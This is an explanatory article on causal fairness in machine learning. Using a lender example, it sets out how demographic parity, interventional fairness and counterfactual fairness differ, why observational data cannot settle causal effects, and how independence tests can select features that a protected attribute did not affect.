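# Fairness without causal graphs: whether observational data suffice to remove a protected attribute's causal effect from predictions

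## What does it mean to remove a protected attribute's causal effect from a prediction?

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex or religion, that should not influence how an institution treats a person. Banks, insurers, employers and courts use statistical models to predict how people will behave. These predictions can depend on a protected attribute even when it is not an input to the model, because the attribute affects other inputs. Causal fairness is the branch of machine learning research that studies whether a prediction would have been different if the attribute had been different.

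Most methods in the field start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, calls detailed knowledge of that graph a demanding assumption. Someone has to know, for every pair of variables, whether one affects the other and in which direction. Institutions usually have only observational data, meaning records of what happened without any experiment that set anyone's attribute. How much those records can establish without a graph depends on what "no effect" means, and the candidate definitions differ more than their wording suggests.

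### A lender, a religion and a place of origin

Suppose a lender wants to predict Y, whether an applicant will repay a loan. The records hold the applicant's religion A, place of origin Z and one credit-relevant feature X, the number of years the applicant has been borrowing. Place of origin affects religion, because people tend to keep the religion they grew up around. It also affects X, because some regions have few banks. Religion affects X too, because in this example some communities discourage loans at interest, so their members borrow late or never. The lender uses some or all of these records to compute a prediction R, such as a credit score.

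Deleting A from the inputs, which the literature calls fairness through unawareness, does not help here. A score that rises with X will be lower for people whose religion kept them from borrowing, even if the lender never looks at the religion column. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, describes a less visible version of this problem, in which a learning algorithm infers gender from a person's name and then exploits whatever correlations the training data contain.

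Deleting the attribute can even introduce an effect that was not there. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer whose aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer who prices on colour alone overcharges that race. If the insurer instead puts both colour and race into an ordinary linear regression, the race term discounts the part of red-car ownership that race explains, leaving an estimate of aggressiveness. Including race in the formula therefore removes its effect on the price.

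### Seeing an attribute and setting it

The graph of the lender's example has the arrows Z → A, Z → X and A → X, plus an arrow into R from each input the lender uses. It has no cycles, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Ancestors of A are its direct or indirect causes, and descendants are its direct or indirect effects, so Z is an ancestor of A and X is a descendant. R is also a descendant if the lender uses A or X. On the path A → X → R, the feature X is a mediator because A's effect passes through it. Z is a common cause of A and X. If the lender had never recorded Z, it would be a hidden common cause, which is much worse.

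Because of Z, religion and borrowing are correlated for two reasons. Suppose members of religion a have short borrowing records, partly because of their religion and partly because many of them come from places with few banks and would have short records whatever they believed. The conditional distribution P(X | A = a) describes the people the lender *sees* with religion a, so it combines both effects.

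P(X | do(A = a)) is the distribution X would have if everyone's religion were set to a and their places of origin were left unchanged. On the graph, do(A = a) deletes every arrow into A. Nobody can carry out this intervention, but it has a precise meaning within the model. A has an effect on X when P(X | do(A = a)) changes with a.

### One applicant under another religion

A graph records which variables affect which, but not how. Structural equations supply the how. Each one fixes a variable's value from its direct causes and a background term, which stands for everything else that matters to that variable:

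A = f(Z, V)

X = g(A, Z, U)

V and U are the background terms of A and X, respectively. The equations are assignments, so changing the right-hand side changes the left, but not the reverse. Applying do(A = a) replaces the equation for A with A = a and leaves the other equation unchanged.

That is enough for questions about a population. A question about one applicant, such as what her score would have been had she belonged to another religion, takes more work because her record is evidence about her own background term. Kusner and colleagues answer such questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three steps. Suppose the equation for X is linear, X = αA + βZ + U, with A and Z coded as 0 or 1, and take an applicant with religion a, origin z and x years of borrowing.

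1. Infer the background term from her record: U = x − αa − βz.
2. Change A: replace its equation with A = a′.
3. Recompute what depends on A: X becomes αa′ + βz + U, which equals x + α(a′ − a).

Her place of origin stays the same, although it is correlated with religion in the population. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) states the general rule, which is to erase the arrows into the protected variable and hold fixed everything it does not affect, directly or indirectly. If the record does not determine U exactly, step 1 gives a probability distribution over U, and the later steps use that distribution instead of a single value.

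Changing only the religion field, A, does not give an applicant's true counterfactual score. If the score is R = λX, this change has no effect because the formula does not contain A. Her true counterfactual score differs from her actual one by λα(a′ − a), because changing A would also change X.

### Three definitions of "no effect"

Demographic parity requires that predictions be statistically independent of A in the data. For every score r and every pair of values a and a′:

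P(R = r | A = a) = P(R = r | A = a′)

Interventional fairness requires that the distribution of predictions would be the same whichever value one set A to:

P(R = r | do(A = a)) = P(R = r | do(A = a′))

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, requires that each individual would have received the same prediction had that individual's A been different. Write R(a) for the score an applicant would get with religion a, computed by the three steps. For an applicant whose actual record is (a, x, z):

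P(R(a) = r | A = a, X = x, Z = z) = P(R(a′) = r | A = a, X = x, Z = z)

The probabilities on both sides reflect uncertainty about the applicant's background term. Kusner and colleagues also consider a stricter version, which requires R(a) and R(a′) to be equal with probability one, but they prefer the looser one. The two versions agree whenever the prediction is a fixed function of background terms and of features that A does not affect.

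In the lender's example, a score can meet the causal definitions without satisfying demographic parity, and vice versa. If a score uses only place of origin, setting A does not change any applicant's score, so it is interventionally and counterfactually fair. It still violates demographic parity, because members of different religious groups come from different places and so their scores differ. Now suppose the lender instead scores each applicant by X minus the average X of their religious group. The groups then have equal average scores. But the gap between the groups' average X was α + βδ, where α is the effect of religion and δ is the difference in the groups' average Z, so the lender has subtracted βδ too much. Setting a person's religion from 0 to 1 therefore changes the score by −βδ, even though the score fully satisfies demographic parity when the distributions within the groups differ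 only in their averages.

Counterfactual fairness implies interventional fairness, because if no applicant's predictive distribution changes, the average over applicants does not change either. The converse is false. Kusner and colleagues point out that the distributions under do(A = a) and do(A = a′) can be equal despite strong discrimination against half the population and equally strong discrimination in favour of the other half.

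Some versions of interventional fairness add conditions, and one of these can mislead. Kilbertus allows the definition to hold the features at X = x on both sides. Kusner and colleagues give an example where X = A + U and the score is R = λU, so changing A does not change anyone's score. Among people with X = x, though, those with A = a have U = x − a and those with A = a′ have U = x − a′, so the two groups' scores differ by λ times the gap between a and a′. This compares different people who share a value of X, rather than the same person under different values of A.

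Another variant exempts certain pathways. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, give the example of a construction company that hires for strength. Gender affects strength, but they regard the path from gender through strength to the hiring decision as legitimate. Their definition, taken from earlier work by Salimi and colleagues, therefore uses do() on the "admissible" features as well as on A, and sets those features to the same value on both sides. Deciding which features to exempt is a moral or legal judgement. Without any exemptions, the definition covers the attribute's total effect, along every path, so a lender would have to remove religion's total effect on a score that uses X.

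### Three levels of question

The three definitions require different kinds of knowledge. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation tells us about another, P(y | x), intervention concerns what would happen if we acted, P(y | do(x)), and counterfactuals concern what would have happened given what actually did. According to Pearl, no amount of information from one level can settle questions from a higher one. Sales records alone cannot tell a shop what doubling a price would do, because earlier price rises may have happened under other market conditions. Even a controlled experiment leaves counterfactual questions open, because nobody can rerun it on the treated patients to see how they would have fared without treatment.

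Demographic parity is at the level of association, interventional fairness at the level of intervention, and counterfactual fairness at the highest level. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, agrees on where demographic parity and counterfactual fairness belong, and objects to claims that the two are equivalent because such claims hold only under strong causal assumptions, which their proponents tend to leave unstated. A counterfactual can also concern a group rather than a single person. The highest level in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) includes the distribution of an outcome under one treatment among units that received another. An example is the distribution of scores that members of one religion would have received had they belonged to another.

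A lender with only observational data can check demographic parity directly but needs assumptions for anything more. The main dispute is over how strong those assumptions must be.

### The part the lender already knows

The task is easier than causal inference usually is because the lender writes the equation that produces the prediction, R. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) models the prediction as a node with arrows coming in from its inputs and none going out. Chikahara likewise contrasts the unknown functions that generate people's features with the known function that a model uses to compute the prediction.

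If the lender scores by R = 3X + Z, the lender knows from the formula how R responds to X, but not how X responds to A. The lender doesn't need to know how A affects repayment, Y, because a prediction can be free of A's effect even if repayment is not. Kusner and colleagues emphasize this distinction between the prediction and the outcome because outcomes in historical data may already reflect discrimination. If they do, a predictor that reproduced Y perfectly would reproduce the discrimination too.

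From this starting point they derive a simple sufficient condition: a prediction is counterfactually fair if it is a function of non-descendants of A. To prove this, let W be any variable that A does not affect, directly or indirectly. The first of the three steps infers the background terms from the person's actual record, so the result is the same whichever alternative value of A is considered. The second step replaces only the equation for A. The third computes W from its own equation and those of its ancestors. A appears in none of these equations, since otherwise W would be a descendant of A. W therefore has the same distribution under a and under a′. The argument applies to several such variables jointly, and hence to any function of them.

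The proof requires only that every input be a non-descendant of A. The function can be nonlinear, and the equations can be unknown. In the lender's example, Z is a non-descendant, so a score based on place of origin is counterfactually fair, though the proof doesn't settle whether a lender ought to use it. Background terms such as U are not effects of A either, so any function of U is also counterfactually fair, but the lender can use one only if it can obtain U. Zuo and colleagues prove the corresponding result for interventional fairness, where the inputs may also include admissible features.

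The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A prediction may use descendants of A if its overall dependence on A disappears, but Kusner and colleagues note that this will not happen in general.

### Leaving affected inputs out, or cancelling the effect

It is easy to make a prediction fair in any of these senses if it doesn't have to be useful. A lender who gives every applicant the same score removes the effect of religion, along with the effect of everything else. Silva gives the example of a coin flip, which is counterfactually fair but has a high loss (a measure of prediction error). The goal is to remove the effect of A while keeping as much as possible of the information that helps predict Y.

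One strategy is to use only inputs that A did not affect. Its guarantee follows from the non-descendant result, and the lender needs only a correct list of unaffected inputs, not the structural equations. But Zuo and colleagues report that disregarding descendants notably reduces predictive performance, and Kusner and colleagues expect that in many problems few recorded variables, if any, will be unaffected by a demographic attribute. The lender would have to give up X and score people by where they come from.

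The other strategy keeps affected inputs and cancels the effect. Let the score be R = λX + μA + νZ. Substituting the linear equation for X gives

R = (λα + μ)A + (λβ + ν)Z + λU

and A drops out exactly when μ = −λα. The score is then λ(X − αA) + νZ. In terms of the three steps, changing a to a′ raises X by α(a′ − a), and the correction takes the same amount away. Kilbertus and colleagues use this device for proxies, variables such as a name that stand in for the attribute: they tune the predictor's direct dependence on the proxy so that it offsets the influence that reaches the prediction through other features. Cancelling requires A as an input, which is the opposite of unawareness. It also requires α.

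In the insurance example, an ordinary regression cancels the effect of race without any added constraint. With colour X = αA + βU and accidents Y = γU, the best linear prediction of Y from colour and race has coefficients γ/β on X and −αγ/β on A, which combine to γU. The cancellation fails in another example from Kusner and colleagues, where A is race, X is the neighbourhood a person lives in and Y is an arrest record. Heavier policing in some neighbourhoods itself produces more arrests, so Y = γU + θX. The regression's prediction now keeps a term αθA, because the regression is fitted to Y and race affects Y. A lender has the same problem if applicants' repayment depends on their borrowing history.

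The cancellation therefore has to be deliberate. Kusner and colleagues tried it in 2017 on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades with race and sex as the protected attributes. They judged that race and sex affected both available inputs, the admission test and earlier grades, so they could not use only unaffected inputs. They predicted each input from race and sex, kept the residuals (the part of each score that this prediction misses) and predicted the first-year grade from those. The typical error was 0.918, against 0.894 for a model that only omitted race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. The increase in error is modest, but the residuals are free of the attributes' effect only if the model behind them is right, and that model assumed that whatever else shapes the scores is independent of race and sex. The lender cannot assume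 this about religion, because place of origin affects both religion and borrowing.

Later work has tried to avoid choosing a causal model by hand. *FairPFN* (2025) presents a pre-trained model for tabular data that receives only observational data, and reports that it matched methods with access to inferred causal information on two real-world datasets. Both datasets came with established causal graphs that the results could be compared against, which a lender without a graph could not do.

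## Why can the data alone not show whether the attribute influences a prediction?

The lender knows the scoring formula but not whether the protected attribute affects the formula's inputs, and it may not be able to find out from the data, however many records it has. An example with only two variables shows why.

### Two coins that usually agree

Let A and X each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let them agree 80% of the time. The lender's records then contain these proportions of people:

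| | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The lender scores by R = X. Suppose A causes X, where A is a fair coin and X equals A with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the other value. Then P(R = 1 | do(A = 1)) is 0.8 and P(R = 1 | do(A = 0)) is 0.2, so setting A to 1 instead of 0 raises the chance that R = 1 by 0.6. Now suppose X causes A, where X is the fair coin and A equals X with probability 0.8. Setting A removes the arrow from X to A and does not change X, so the chance that R = 1 is 0.5 whether A is set to 0 or 1.

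Both models produce exactly the same table. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, trace this to an identity:

P(a) P(x | a) = P(a, x) = P(x) P(a | x)

A model in which X causes A can produce any table that a model in which A causes X can produce. A larger sample would only make the estimates of the four proportions more precise, and those proportions are the same in both models.

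### Graphs that fit the same data

In larger graphs, data can sometimes help determine which way the arrows point. The graphs A → X → W, A ← X ← W and A ← X → W all imply that A and W are independent among people with the same X. In A → X ← W, A and W are independent in the whole population but generally dependent among people with the same X. Data can therefore distinguish this last graph from the other three, but not those three from one another.

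Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl give a test for this. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states it in current vocabulary, saying that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the set of links, ignoring direction. A v-structure is a place where arrows from two unlinked variables meet at a third. Verma and Pearl also condense each class of equivalent graphs into one partly directed graph, which keeps only the arrowheads shared by every graph in the class.

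In the lender's example, place of origin, religion and borrowing history are all linked to one another, so no v-structure is possible, and all six ways of drawing the arrows without a cycle are equivalent. Religion affects borrowing history in only three of the six. The lender can reject the wrong graphs by knowing that a person's place of origin precedes their borrowing, but the correlations don't show this order. Algorithms that learn graphs from observations also identify a graph only up to Markov equivalence, according to *The Causal Description Gap* (2026).

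Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, turned Pearl's claim about the three levels of question into a theorem. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises it, observational data underdetermine interventional and counterfactual quantities for almost all structural models. The theorem implies that some of these quantities cannot be determined from observational data alone, but it does not rule out determining others.

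### One score, two explanations

The coin example leaves open whether A affects the score at all. Even when everyone agrees that it does, they can still dispute the route the effect takes. Kilbertus and colleagues call a feature a *resolving variable* if A influences it in a way one accepts as non-discriminatory. Their example is language skills, which an employer may legitimately require even though they depend on an applicant's country of origin. Another example is department choice in the dispute over Berkeley admissions, which *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) re-examines. A prediction exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if some directed path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. In a hiring example in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), education is resolving and experience is not, so an effect of A that reaches the prediction through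 experience is unresolved.

An *observational criterion* is any test that depends only on the joint distribution of A, the features, Y and R. Demographic parity and equalized odds are both observational criteria. Equalized odds requires R to be independent of A among people with the same outcome, so those who repay have the same distribution of scores in every group, and so do those who default. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds and constructed two scenarios that it cannot distinguish.

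Hardt and colleagues proved that group membership, repayment and the best score can have the same joint distribution in two different scenarios. In the first, group membership affects income, and income alone determines the chance of repaying. The best score is income, which does not seem directly discriminatory. In the second, group membership affects repayment in some other way, and the applicant's financial activity is related to the group only through repayment. The best score then adds a bonus or penalty for group membership to the record of financial activity, which looks like profiling.

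Kilbertus and colleagues proved their Theorem 1 by rebuilding the scenarios as two causal graphs over the same variables. The theorem concerns the optimal predictor, which predicts Y best from everything recorded, and the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds. No observational criterion can generally determine whether either predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even when the resolving variables are already specified.

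### The proof

Let A and Y take the values −1 and 1, let X₁ be income and X₂ financial activity, both on an arbitrary scale, and write σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The structural equations are:

| | Income graph | Profiling graph |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or −1, equally likely | 1 or −1, equally likely |
| X₁ | normal with variance 1; mean A + 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise A − 1 | A + X₂ |
| Y | 1 with probability σ(2X₁), otherwise −1 | 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise −1 |
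| X₂ | X₁ − A | Y plus standard normal noise |
| R | X₁ | A + X₂ |

Any joint distribution of A, R and Y factors into P(A) P(R | A) P(Y | A, R), so comparing the three factors is enough.

1. P(A) is the same by construction.
2. In the income graph, R given A is the mixture of two normal distributions in the table. In the profiling graph, R = A + Y + noise, and Y is 1 with probability σ(2A), which gives the same mixture.
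3. In the income graph, Y = 1 has probability σ(2R) whatever A is. In the profiling graph, Bayes' rule gives the odds of Y = 1 against Y = −1 as e^(2A) from the group times e^(2X₂) from financial activity. The product is e^(2(A + X₂)), so the probability is again σ(2R).

Since X₁ = R and X₂ = R − A in both graphs, the five variables have the same joint distribution in both. The probability of repayment given all the recorded variables is σ(2R), which rises with R, so R is also the optimal score in both graphs.

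Suppose income is a resolving variable. In the income graph, A affects the score only through income, so the discrimination is resolved. In the profiling graph, A affects the score directly and also through Y and X₂. Neither path passes through income, so the discrimination is unresolved. A criterion that uses only the joint distribution must give the same result for both graphs, so it must be wrong about one of them.

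Equalized odds illustrates the consequences of that error. R violates it in both cases, and the correction in both is to subtract A and score by X₂. This removes the bonus for belonging to a group under the profiling graph, but under the income graph it gives two applicants with the same income different scores because they belong to different groups. Hardt and colleagues describe the latter as a form of "corrective discrimination".

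The lender knows which columns its formula uses, but the joint distribution doesn't include this information. It matters here because X₁ equals A + X₂ for every applicant, so either can produce the same scores. If the formula uses X₁, the income column, every path from A passes through income in both graphs. If it adds A to X₂, both graphs have a path that avoids income. An outside auditor who sees the scores but not the formula therefore cannot tell whether such a path exists, though the lender may be able to.

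If the outcome Y is the only resolving variable, which Kilbertus and colleagues describe as a causal analogue of equalized odds, a lender who scores by X₂ also can't tell from the data whether the score passes. The score passes in the profiling graph, where A affects X₂ only through Y, but fails in the income graph, where none of A's effect on X₂ goes through Y, even though both graphs produce the same data.

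Theorem 1 concerns the routes by which A affects R, however, not whether A has an effect. A has no causes in either graph, so P(R | do(A = a)) equals P(R | A = a), which anyone can estimate from the records. Changing A from −1 to 1 raises the average score by about 3.5 in both graphs, and R violates interventional fairness equally in both unless one exempts income. For a lender who wants to remove the attribute's total effect, the two coins are a more serious obstacle than Theorem 1.

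### How contrived is the example?

The two graphs are not Markov equivalent. The income graph links A and X₂ but not A and Y, so it implies that A and Y are independent given X₁. The profiling graph links A and Y but not A and X₂, so it implies that A and X₂ are independent given Y. The shared distribution has both independences, so under either graph one of them arises because effects happen to cancel.

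Faithfulness rules this out by assuming that every independence in the data reflects missing causal paths. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their example has to violate this assumption. The coin example satisfies it, because A and X are dependent and have a link in both models. The ambiguity therefore remains even under faithfulness.

The cancellation depends on an exact parameter value. If we replace σ(2A) in the profiling graph with σ(2kA), for some number k, the odds of repayment become e^(2(X₁ + (k − 1)A)). Unless k is exactly 1, group membership then still helps predict repayment among people with the same X₁, and anyone with enough data could rule out the income graph. Verma and Pearl cite work showing that, under reasonable assumptions, such coincidences have probability zero. A NIPS 2017 reviewer of the paper by Kilbertus and colleagues called the example clear "though artificial".

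Kilbertus and colleagues reply that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors, and the algebra supports this in at least one case. Suppose X₁ is a credit score instead of income, and an agency fitted the score to predict Y from A and X₂. Fitting chooses the weight on A so that A adds nothing further to the prediction, and k no longer has to take a special value. Deliberately cancelling the effect of religion on a score also creates an independence without removing any path. Faithfulness is therefore more plausible for features that nobody designed than for columns that earlier models produced.

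### What the theorem leaves open

The word "generally" is an important qualifier in Theorem 1. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) restates the result as "it is not always possible to tell from observational data alone." No rule that uses only the joint distribution can classify every predictor correctly. A lender can still build a useful predictor that is safe given some modest additional fact, well short of a full causal graph. Hardt and colleagues similarly say that an observational test cannot prove a predictor fair or unfair, but that failing one can identify a concern that deserves scrutiny.

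Timing is one such fact, and how much it helps depends on which variable came first. Suppose that A came before X in the coin example and that a hidden common cause may affect both. If everyone's A were set to 1, the 40% of people with A = 1 and X = 1 would keep X = 1, the 10% with A = 1 and X = 0 would keep X = 0, and the other half could have X = 0 or X = 1. The chance that R = 1 would be between 0.4 and 0.9. By the same reasoning, it would be between 0.1 and 0.6 if everyone's A were set to 0. Changing A from 0 to 1 could therefore shift the chance by anything from −0.2 to 0.8, so even the sign of the effect is unknown.

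If X came before A, then A cannot have affected X, so the score R = X is free of A's effect. Verma and Pearl point out that a hidden common cause may still explain a correlation when timing rules out an arrow. That possibility is harmless here, because setting A would leave X, and therefore the score, unchanged whether X caused A or something unrecorded caused both.

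## Can data show which inputs the attribute did not affect?

The attribute cannot have affected a feature that came before it, but almost nothing in a lender's records comes before an applicant's race or sex. The lender needs another way to tell which later features the attribute did not affect, and those may be nearly all it can use to build a fair score. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that, for almost every causal model in which all variables are discrete, a function of the features is counterfactually fair only if it uses no descendant of the attribute.

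In the coin example, a correlation between A and X was consistent with an arrow in either direction. Finding no correlation is more informative because, if we assume faithfulness, it rules out an arrow from A to X.

### How an effect shows up as dependence

The tool for deriving this is d-separation, a rule for reading independences off a causal graph. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. To hold a variable fixed is to compare only people who share its value. Each node B in the middle of a path is either open or closed:

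- If two arrows meet at B (→ B ←), B is a collider. It is closed unless the analyst holds B or one of its descendants fixed.
- Any other B is open unless the analyst holds it fixed.

A path is closed if any node on it is closed. If every path between two variables is closed, they are independent given the variables the analyst holds fixed. Faithfulness is the assumption that they are dependent if any path between them is open.

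If X is independent of A given some set of non-descendants of A, then A does not affect X. If A did affect X, a directed path A → … → X would connect them. That path would contain no colliders, and every node after A would be a descendant of A. Conditioning only on non-descendants would therefore leave the path open, and A and X would be dependent.

When A has no causes in the system, the analyst can test whether X ⊥ A (X is independent of A) without conditioning on other variables. This test also accepts every harmless feature, because every path from A starts with an arrow leaving A, so any path to a non-descendant must contain a collider, which blocks it.

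When A has causes Z and the lender has recorded all of them, the test becomes X ⊥ A | Z:

P(X = x | A = a, Z = z) = P(X = x | Z = z)

Paths that start with an arrow out of A stay open or closed as before, because Z contains no descendants of A. Paths that start with an arrow into A go through one of its causes, and holding that cause fixed closes them. So X again passes the test exactly when it is not a descendant of A.

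Suppose the lender's applicants come in equal numbers from two regions. In one, 80% belong to religion 1 and 70% live far from a bank. In the other, the figures are 20% and 30%. Religion has no effect on where anyone lives. Overall, 62% of religion 1 live far from a bank, against 38% of everyone else, so distance fails the test X ⊥ A. Within each region, the same share of both groups lives far from a bank, so distance passes once the lender holds the region, Z, fixed. Years of borrowing fails either way, because religion affects it.

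### Hidden causes cost accuracy

If the lender never recorded place of origin, distance from a bank fails the only test available, and the lender drops a feature it could safely have used. Years of borrowing still fails, because a path through a hidden common cause does not close the directed path from religion to borrowing, and the two associations cannot cancel exactly under faithfulness. Hidden common causes can therefore make the score less accurate by making an unaffected feature fail, but they cannot make an affected feature pass.

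*Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result that allows for hidden variables, and adds a rule that can show that A did not affect some of the features that fail. The rule requires a variable W that is dependent on A given Z but independent of the feature given Z. If A affected the feature, the open path from W to A would continue along the directed path to the feature, so W and the feature would be dependent. Suppose W is the result of a lottery that once gave some applicants places at religious schools, and the winners more often belong to religion 1 today. If religion affected how far people live from a bank, winners and losers would live at different distances. If they don't, religion did not affect distance, so distance is safe to use even when place of origin is missing from the records.

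The rules come from Entner, Hoyer and Spirtes (2013), *Data-driven covariate selection for nonparametric estimation of causal effects*. Another of the rules confirms that an effect exists. Li and colleagues show that when no rule applies, graphs with and without the effect imply the same independences, so no further independence test can tell them apart. A cautious lender would leave those undecided features out. Garcez Vicente, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar (2026) proved in *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* that the rules also hold when there are feedback loops among the background variables. In their example, lifestyle affects health, health affects employment, and employment affects lifestyle.

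### Wrong timing and too little data

The derivation requires that Z contain no descendants of A, and the lender has to know this from outside the data. Suppose religion affects which neighbourhood people live in now, and neighbourhood affects years of borrowing, with no other connection between religion and borrowing. Religion and borrowing are then independent among people in the same neighbourhood. A lender who wrongly lists current neighbourhood among the causes of religion will conclude that religion does not affect borrowing. This error occurs even though faithfulness holds, because conditioning on neighbourhood, a mediator, blocks the path from religion to borrowing. The lender cannot detect the mistake from the data, because the graph in which neighbourhood causes both religion and borrowing is Markov equivalent to the true one.

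Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can go wrong in this way. *Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) extends the theory to background variables that the treatment may have affected, but some effects remain undecidable in that case too.

A test can also miss a real effect if there are too few records. Suppose 55% of one religious group and 50% of another have a savings account, and religion causes the whole difference. If the lender has 200 records from each group, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, as large as the difference itself. A test at the usual 5% significance level would then detect the effect only about 17% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the lender would need nearly 1,600 records per group.

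Failing to detect dependence does not prove independence. In small samples, a test can pass an affected feature, so its errors are no longer only on the safe side. A stricter significance level makes this worse. At the 1% level, the same test detects the effect only about 6% of the time. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) also warns that a low rejection rate does not establish conditional independence. Testing given Z is even harder because it divides the same records among many combinations of causes.

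### Two harmless-looking features that reveal the attribute

Faithfulness can fail even with unlimited data. Let X₁ be a fair coin unrelated to A, and let X₂ = X₁ XOR A, which is 1 when exactly one of X₁ and A is 1. X₂ is 1 half the time whatever the value of A, so each feature is independent of A even though A affects X₂. But X₁ XOR X₂ equals A, so a score that uses both features can reproduce the attribute exactly. Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, call such information synergistic and compare it to encryption, where reading a message takes both the ciphertext and the key. They measure discrimination for subsets of features rather than only one feature at a time.

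A joint test compares the distribution of the pair (X₁, X₂) across values of A:

| | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two rows have no outcome in common, so a few dozen records are enough to detect the dependence. But the joint test doesn't show which feature to drop, because the table would be the same if X₂ were the fair coin and X₁ were X₂ XOR A.

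A nearly fair coin causes much the same trouble in practice as an exactly fair one. If X₁ is 1 with probability 0.51, then X₂ is 1 with probability 0.51 when A = 0 and 0.49 when A = 1. Detecting that difference by testing X₂ alone would take about 9,800 records per group for an 80% chance of success. Noise does not remove the problem. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) uses a noisy XOR of fair coins as its example of variables that are causally linked yet independent in pairs. Real records could contain such a pair if, for example, a database masked a sensitive column with a random key and stored both the key and the result.

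The joint test has a further advantage. Suppose Z contains all of A's causes and every value of A occurs at every value of Z, a condition called positivity. Z is then an adjustment set, meaning that holding it fixed leaves only the causal part of the association between A and the score. If the features are jointly independent of A given Z, so is any score R computed from them and Z, and

P(R = r | do(A = a)) = Σ_z P(R = r | A = a, Z = z) P(Z = z) = Σ_z P(R = r | Z = z) P(Z = z)

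The last expression does not contain a, so the score is interventionally fair. The derivation did not use faithfulness. However, the score may not be counterfactually fair. For example, a score equal to X₂ has the same distribution whichever value A is set to, but changing A would flip every individual's score. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences sets any lower limit on the share of people whose value would stay the same if A changed.

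### Selecting features by testing

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, turned such tests into a procedure for an institution that wants to add new columns to its data. The institution first names the admissible features, K, through which A may influence the prediction. In their credit card example, race and gender are protected and expected monthly usage is admissible. They use the version of interventional fairness that sets K as well as A. A classifier that uses only K satisfies this but tends to be inaccurate. To find more inputs, their algorithm SeqSel works in two phases:

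1. Keep a feature X if X ⊥ A | K′ for some subset K′ of the admissible features, including the empty set. Call the kept features C.
2. Among the remaining features, keep X if X ⊥ Y | K, C.

Phase 1 deliberately holds descendants of A fixed, which was a mistake in the neighbourhood example. A directed path from A to X that avoided K′ would stay open, so a feature that passes can receive A's effect only through features the institution has declared acceptable. Phase 2 keeps features that may carry A's effect by other routes but add nothing to the prediction of Y, so the best possible predictor does not use them.

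By their Theorem 1, a feature is safe to add exactly when it passes one of the two phases or would not be a descendant of A if all arrows into K were removed. Independence tests cannot find every feature of the last type. Suppose A affects X only through an admissible feature, and another variable, U, affects both that feature and X. X is dependent on A when the analyst holds nothing fixed. Holding the admissible feature fixed closes the path through it but opens one through U, because the feature is a collider, affected by both A and U. X therefore fails both tests, although it is safe.

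The theorem assumes faithfulness, and its proof also assumes that A has no causes in the graph and that Y affects no other variable. It also assumes that the predictor is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it uses the true probability of Y given its inputs, and that it stays the same under interventions. Galhotra and colleagues note that the phase 2 features are safe only if the classifier is optimal. In their experiments, several phase 2 features had non-zero importance in the trained classifier, so the classifier used them and the theorem's guarantee does not cover it. An institution can avoid this problem by skipping phase 2. In theory, this loses no accuracy, because those features add nothing to the best predictor.

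With n features, the number of tests SeqSel needs is proportional to n times up to 2 to the power of the number of admissible features. That is far fewer than learning a whole graph generally takes. A faster version, GrpSel, tests all the features together and keeps them all if they pass. Otherwise, it splits them randomly in half and repeats the process on each half. If only k features fail, the number of tests grows with k log n instead of n.

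Galhotra and colleagues tried both in 2022 on data about hospital visits (MEPS), credit risk (German), reoffending (Compas) and income (Adult). They measured conditional mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent given a third. The table shows this measure first for A and the recorded outcome Y, then for A and GrpSel's prediction R, each given the admissible features.

| Data | A | Admissible features | Y | R | Tests, SeqSel | Tests, GrpSel |
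|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS (1) | race | arthritis diagnosis | 0.015 | 0.0 | 343 | 247 |
| MEPS (2) | race | arthritis diagnosis, mental health | 0.014 | 0.0 | 420 | 390 |
| German | age | account status | 0.018 | 0.002 | 525 | 81 |
| Compas | race | prior convictions, age, charge severity | 0.01 | 0.0 | 257 | 83 |
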